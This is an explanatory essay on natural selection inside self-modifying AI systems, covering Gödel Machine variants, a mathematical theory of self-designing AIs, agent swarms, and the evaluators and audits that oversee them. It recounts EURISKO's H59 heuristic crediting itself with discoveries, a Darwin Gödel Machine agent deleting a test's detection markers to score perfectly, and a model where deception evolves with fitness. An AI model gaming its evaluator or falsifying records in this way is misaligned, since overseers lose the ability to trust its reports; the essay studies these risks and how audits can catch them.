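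On 60 Polyglot tasks, both systems started at 50.8% and each had a budget of 200 evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without borrowing between lines. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has neither kind of edit but scored higher than 74.6%, so differences of a few points may just reflect chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent repetitions.

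The original Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to propose improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent also edit the procedure that proposes and applies changes, so its descendants can inherit a different way of producing variants as well as different tools.

### Harris's tree of self-designed programs

These systems raise the question of whether repeated self-modification must eventually produce fitter agents. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London shows that it need not. His model places all possible programs on an infinite tree. Each program designs its possible successors with fixed probabilities, and no line ever returns to an earlier program. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. For each child:

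amount of child = chance that the parent designs it × parent's fitness × amount of parent

The simplest tree is a single line in which each program designs only one successor. If each successor is worse than the last, fitness keeps falling because there is never an alternative to select. The Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive has a similar structure, although its scores didn't steadily fall.

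Even when lines compete, the fittest program today may not have the most descendants later. Suppose program A leaves four copies in the first round, but those copies and all their descendants leave only one each. Program B and all its descendants leave two each. After three rounds, A has four descendants and B has eight. After ten, A still has four and B has 1,024. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly evaluates an agent by its descendants, but it uses their test results instead of this exponent.

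If there is an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, a condition called η-locking is enough for average fitness to approach the highest reachable value. Under η-locking, every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further copies of itself. A weaker condition requires only that every program have at least a chance η of producing a child as fit as itself. This sets a minimum for long-run growth, but average fitness can still go up and down forever.

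The proof starts with a level just below that highest value. Eventually some program exceeds the level and produces locked copies, which multiply faster than the level. The other programs together grow no faster than the level, because any that exceed it keep losing a fraction η of their offspring to the locked group. The locked group therefore takes over. With a growth advantage of 10% per round, its size relative to the rest would increase nearly 14,000-fold in 100 rounds.

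Inside one AI system, the evaluator, rather than people, would set fitness. Locking would be easy to approximate, because the control program could leave successful instructions unchanged and keep starting subagents from them while also trying new versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does something similar by keeping old agents available as parents. But those agents don't copy themselves every round, and having more children lowers their chance of being chosen, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly to the archive.

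The theorem also ignores chance losses, which matter in small groups. With an η of 0.02, a first generation of 50 subagents would contain one locked copy on average, but about 36% of the time there would be none. Harris defines heritability more strictly than Lewontin did. A trait counts as heritable only if every possible child of a program with that trait also has it, so a trait that passes to 99% of children would not count.

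Rising fitness can include rising deception. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who judge it, and the two vary independently. Under η-locking with limited fitness, evolution pushes both to their highest reachable levels. Subagents could evolve the same way if their evaluator rewarded reports that merely looked convincing.

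The model fits some subagents poorly because it leaves out communication and gives each program on the tree a single parent. Harris acknowledges that it also excludes recombination and merged code. Subagents working on one problem often exchange results, and some systems now do this on a very large scale.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The effort involved roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

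OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches. Later, it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance, and the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first one started. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* likens the search to evolution because the agents produced variants, kept promising ones and passed information to later attempts.

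The account gives good evidence of variation, because the groups pursued different approaches. It also describes a way inheritance could occur, since the new prompts drew on the agents' earlier results. But it doesn't show how closely later work resembled the work it came from, or whether the agents passed on their insights over many rounds.

The evidence for differential fitness is weaker still. Codex selected useful insights, so there may have been selection among ideas, but the account doesn't include how many later prompts each insight reached. It also doesn't establish selection among agents or groups, because it has no record of successful groups receiving more agents or of the company shutting down unsuccessful ones.

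The number of agents doesn't determine whether natural selection is acting on them. If 10,000 identical agents worked separately and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. Even if one did, nothing would have evolved.

### When every subagent shares its ideas

When subagents share ideas, their lines of descent become less distinct. If every subagent immediately adopts the best idea, they no longer differ in that respect, just as the four routines no longer differed in their checks once they had all adopted the best one's.

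The effect of partial sharing depends on which ideas go into the common pool. Suppose each new subagent gets half of its approach from its own parent and half from the pool, and the selected parents are 5 points above average. If the pool combines everyone's ideas, the next group improves by 2.5 points, as the breeder's equation predicts with a heritability of 0.5. If the pool contains only the selected parents' ideas, the next group improves by the full 5 points, even though the slope from parent to offspring is still 0.5. The equation underestimates this gain because it counts only what each subagent inherits from its own parent and omits what it inherits through the pool.

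In both cases, differences between lines halve every round, so only about 3% of the original difference would remain after five rounds unless new variation appeared. A designer can slow this down by keeping groups apart, as OpenAI seems to have done, so that several approaches have time to develop before they mix.

Family trees can omit this sort of inheritance. When an agent in the Mendel Gödel Machine learns from another line, the system records the child only under the line whose code was edited. The child may have inherited from both lines, so a calculation based on the recorded parent could miss part of what it inherited.

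When subagents share many ideas with each other, it may be more useful to treat the ideas, rather than the subagents, as the population. A proof strategy that spreads from one subagent's context to a thousand others has multiplied, even if the program never copied the subagent that thought of it. Versions of the strategy can differ, and some may spread further because they work better or are easier to explain.

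Testing this would require a record of where each idea came from, how it changed and how often other subagents used it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI. If OpenAI kept those messages, researchers could use them to trace ideas and measure how faithfully the agents passed them on. They could then give new groups of agents different versions of the same idea to test whether its content affects how far it spreads.

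## Does selection serve the whole system or the part?

An idea may reach a thousand subagents because it helps them with their work, or because it comes with an instruction to pass it on. Lewontin's conditions can hold either way, so selection inside an AI system can improve the system, do nothing for it or harm it.

A part is useful if the evaluator keeps or copies it because it contributes to the system's work, as with a routine that repairs damaged databases. A part is self-promoting if it spreads through its own effect on how the system scores, stores or copies parts, as with a note containing an instruction to copy it into every new file. A part can be both. Self-promotion doesn't require intention. For example, the t gene in mice spreads because sperm pass it to more than its share of offspring.

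Some parts last without helping the system or promoting themselves, such as the general advice that survived in the cache because the agent retrieved it often. A better measure would solve that problem. It might not solve self-promotion, because a part that can change its own score can also do so under the better measure.

An experiment can show whether a system copies a routine because of its work or because of its self-promotion. The owner lets the routine do its usual work but stops it from changing scores, records or other files. If the system still copies the routine as often as before, its success came from its work. If the system copies it less often, at least some of its success came from self-promotion.

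### One round with both traits

Suppose that a part's fitness, before dividing by the average, is:

fitness = 1 + 0.5 (if useful) + 0.2 (if self-promoting)

Half the parts are useful and half are self-promoting. If the two traits are independent, a quarter of the parts have both, and exact copying gives these results:

| Type of part | Share before | Fitness | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
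| Neither | 25% | 1.0 | 18.5% |
| Useful only | 25% | 1.5 | 27.8% |
| Self-promoting only | 25% | 1.2 | 22.2% |
| Both | 25% | 1.7 | 31.5% |

Useful parts rise from 50% to 59.3% of the population, and self-promoting parts rise from 50% to 53.7%. The Price equation gives the same increases. Half the parts have each trait, so each trait has a variance of 0.25. The average fitness is 1.35, so usefulness rises by 0.5 × 0.25 / 1.35, or about 0.093, and self-promotion rises by 0.2 × 0.25 / 1.35, or about 0.037.

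Now suppose that every part has exactly one of the traits. Useful parts have a fitness of 1.5 and self-promoting parts 1.2, so self-promotion falls from 50% to 44.4% in one round. The bonus for self-promotion is the same as before, but having it now means not being useful:

change in self-promotion = (0.2 × variance + 0.5 × covariance with usefulness) / average fitness

The covariance between the traits is −0.25, which makes the change about −0.056. Self-promotion would spread only if its bonus were greater than 0.5.

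A strict length limit on notes would push a system towards this case, because self-promotion would leave less room for useful advice. Without a limit, a note can include a self-promoting sentence and remain almost as useful. If the traits start out independent and the bonuses stay the same, about 92% of the parts will have both traits after 20 rounds. Rewarding usefulness therefore doesn't remove self-promotion from useful parts.

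### The rule that claimed credit

Something close to pure self-promotion appeared in EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976. The program looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and games. It used rules of thumb called heuristics, which it could modify to make new ones. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, based on how useful it had been (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). Other things being equal, the program chose heuristics with a higher Worth.

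EURISKO also recorded where its concepts came from. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, all these records contained Lenat's name at first, but over time more and more of them contained the names of heuristics.

One of the first heuristics the program made, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see at first what made it so good. He then found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards he added. He solved the problem by adding a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program couldn't change.

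H59 raised its own score, but Lenat doesn't mention it leaving any descendants. A later account on LessWrong adds that claiming credit would make EURISKO use the heuristic more often. That could have led to offspring, because EURISKO had a rule that it was worth trying to generalise anything it had often used successfully.

Another heuristic recommended deleting all heuristics that EURISKO had made. It was one of the first that EURISKO chose to delete, which ended the problem. Parts that hasten their own deletion tend to disappear, while self-promoting parts like H59 stay, so a library could fill up with self-promoting parts even if both kinds arose equally often.

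EURISKO resembles a modern AI agent that scores its stored routines and can edit its own files. EURISKO's heuristics were structured pieces of Lisp code rather than instructions for a language model, but in both systems, a part that can change the scores can raise its own without helping the whole system.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents edit their own code, has produced a similar case. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* recounts that one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. Like H59, which falsified the record of who had made a discovery, this agent was a part that could change something the evaluator used to judge it.

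### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra, the artificial world of competing programs, with one handwritten program that could copy itself. Copying errors produced variants. In terms of the example above, Tierra had no bonus for usefulness. A program's fitness depended only on how well it survived and copied itself.

Ray's original program had 80 instructions. According to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, the smallest self-copying program to evolve had 22 and could reproduce almost six times as fast. Programs of over 23,000 instructions also appeared, though the larger ones soon died out.

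Parasites became short in a different way, by losing the block of instructions for copying and using a neighbour's instead. A typical parasite had only 45 instructions, while its host had 80. If copying time were proportional to length, the parasite could make about 16 copies in the time the host needed to make nine.

This advantage lasts only while there are enough hosts. If parasites replaced every host, none of them could reproduce. The fixed bonus of 0.2 in the example is too simple for parts that depend on others, because their bonus shrinks as they spread. In Tierra, some hosts also became immune, and some programs used parasites' processing time for themselves. Ray found other parasites that did not harm their hosts.

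Parasites had appeared in much earlier digital worlds. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) describes experiments that Nils Barricelli ran in Princeton between 1953 and 1956, in which patterns of numbers reproduced and some became parasites of others. In later work, Barricelli made reproduction depend on a task. Patterns competing for the same space played a simple game, and only the winner could reproduce.

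Avida, a world similar to Tierra, also gives programs more running time if they carry out certain calculations, so their fitness depends partly on usefulness (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024, *Computational Life*). The programs still copy themselves, so a variant that copies faster also has an advantage.

These worlds may not keep producing new kinds of parasite indefinitely. Taylor and colleagues point out that many digital worlds have a burst of interesting activity and then settle into a nearly stable state. They conclude that variation, differential reproduction and inheritance aren't enough for open-ended evolution.

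Tierra is less like a modern AI system than EURISKO is. Tierra's programs copied themselves, whereas in a modern system a control program usually starts and stops the subagents. The two are more alike if subagents can start further instances or write to a shared memory. A self-promoting note in that memory doesn't need its own copying code, because the language model that reads it can already copy a file. The note would use the model to spread, much as a parasite in Tierra used its host's copying code.

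### Self-copying programs from random code

Both Tierra and Avida began with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started instead with about 131,000 random programs, each 64 bytes long. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and the computer did not score them.

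At first, hardly any of them did anything coherent. In many runs, a program eventually appeared that wrote a copy of itself over its partner, and its descendants then took over the population. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran each of the following versions 1,000 times:

| Version | Runs in which self-copying programs took over |
|---|---|
| 16,000 epochs with rare random changes | about 40% |
| 16,000 epochs with no random changes and fixed pairings | about 50% |
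| 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| 128 epochs, with one handwritten self-copying program added | 22% |

The handwritten program could copy itself from the start, but it usually failed to take over. When it came second in a pair, the program in front could destroy it. Random changes could also destroy it.

The programming language also made a large difference. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-copying program the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. None arose by chance, even after billions of executions, but handwritten ones often took over when the researchers added them.

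Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves. A follow-up from July 2026, with two of the same authors, casts doubt on this. The original study had recognised self-copying programs only when they took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds them directly, by running a program repeatedly with random partners and checking how much of it survives. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find one that could copy itself:

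| How the programs arose | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but treating the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |
| Random changes to 1% of bytes per step, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Random changes to 1% of bytes per step, using the mix that needed 94,000 | 990,000 |

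The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for a program to write its copy at the start of its partner. Random search therefore beat interaction only when the researchers chose a favourable mix of bytes. With all values equally likely, interaction was about 6 times as efficient as making new programs and 88 times as efficient as changing old ones. The follow-up shows that interaction isn't an unusually powerful way to find self-copying programs, but it doesn't show that any random process works as well. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had earlier found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

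Random changes can produce a program able to copy itself, but it can't take over unless it can interact with other programs by writing to them. Knierim and colleagues also tried cancelling interactions that copied together too many previously separate pieces. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over.

Of the three cases, this one is the least like a modern AI system, which has a task, an evaluator and usually some limits on what each part can change. But it shows that a population can fill with self-copying parts that nobody designed or rewarded. The results from Forth and SUBLEQ suggest that this is more likely when self-copying takes very little code. In an AI agent that follows written instructions and can edit its own memory, self-copying may take only one sentence. If so, limiting which files a note can affect would probably help more than trying to prevent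 such sentences from arising.

### Faster search for the wrong target

A system can also go wrong without any self-promoting parts if its evaluator has the wrong target. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao study this in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, using a model of how populations adjust when their environment changes.

In each generation of the model, individuals choose one of two actions. With probability p, only those who chose action A reproduce. Otherwise, only those who chose action B do. A lineage that always chose A would die out the first time B succeeded, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a share p of its members choosing A. If the actual share is f, the growth it loses per generation is:

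loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p has changed from 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the population still has an f of 0.4, which makes the loss 0.081, but one individual in 10,000 already has an f of 0.6. Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population can adapt. The times below are averages over 200,000 simulations.

| Kind of adaptation | What happens to the lineage with an f of 0.4 | Generations to cut the loss by 99% |
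|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It stays the same, and the better lineage replaces it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns a tenth of what it still has to learn, and its offspring inherit this | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, it also tries a change that closes up to half of the remaining gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | It tries ten such changes and keeps the best | 3.9 |

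Darwinian adaptation is slow here because the better lineage starts out rare. Lamarckian adaptation can be even slower if learning is weak. With learning of 1% per generation, it takes 223 generations.

The agent-directed figures also assume, optimistically, that every variant moves in the right direction. With a single variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, yet the time still falls from 22 generations to 6.2, and choosing the best of ten saves only another 2.3. In the experiments where language models rewrote their own instructions, many changes made things worse, so actual searches may gain much less from each attempt.

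Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. If it favours variants closest to 0.5 when 0.6 is still best, the lineage approaches 0.5 as quickly as it would approach a correct target, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. The loss measured by the evaluator falls towards zero, but the real loss falls from 0.081 and levels off at 0.020. With a target of 0.3, the evaluator's measure would still improve steadily, but the real loss would rise to 0.192, more than twice its starting value.

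In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake because reproduction depends on actual outcomes, not the evaluator's scores. The few individuals with an f of 0.6 keep reproducing faster than the rest. Smaller errors in the target do less harm per generation but last longer. If the wrong target is 0.5, these individuals have an advantage of only about 2% per generation and would need roughly 460 generations to become half of the population. With a target of 0.3, they would need about 50.

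Inside an AI system, this correction may never happen. An evaluator often determines both which variants are kept and how many copies they leave, so a part that does better in reality gains nothing if its score is low. For the correction to happen, real results would have to affect which parts survive, and some parts would already need to have the right behaviour, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation. Their target also stays fixed whatever the variants do, so their model covers an evaluator whose scores are simply mistaken but doesn't cover one whose scores a part like H59 can change.

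### What a strong evaluator can do

A good evaluator can keep selection serving the whole system if it checks the parts often enough. Suppose the number of useless, self-promoting parts grows by 20% per round relative to parts with neither trait, and each audit removes 90% of the self-promoting parts. With an audit every 12 rounds, they multiply by 8.9 between audits and then fall to 0.89 of their earlier number, so they gradually disappear. With an audit every 13 rounds, they end each cycle at 1.07 times their earlier number and spread. An audit that removes only half of them would have to run at least every three rounds.

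EURISKO had this kind of supervision. Lenat looked through its work after every 12 hours or so of running time, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked, much as a breeder selects animals. The program's best-known success was designing fleets of warships for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for its victory in a 1981 national tournament and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". He doesn't describe a run without his supervision, so his estimate is hard to check.

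Another evaluator, which tested EURISKO's fleets in simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, worked much more often. A weapon couldn't raise its score by getting credit for a victory that wasn't its own. The program gradually lowered the Worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships that carried them kept losing. It ended up with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while most of its opponents had about 20 large ones. After the organisers changed the rules, a different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

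The winning fleets served Lenat's purpose, but they relied on loopholes in the game. Under its rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. That was a good way to win the tournament but would have been useless to a real navy, and a strong evaluator would have led a navy to such designs just as efficiently.

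Frequent audits can also fail if some self-promoting parts inherit a feature that the audit doesn't detect. Suppose self-promoting parts make up 1% of a library and the audit can't recognise a tenth of them. It could remove all the others and still leave one undetectable part in every thousand. If those parts grow by 20% per round compared with the rest, they will make up half of the library after about 38 rounds. Running the same audit more often wouldn't slow them down. The owner would need a different kind of check, such as temporarily removing a sample of parts to see whether the system's work gets worse.
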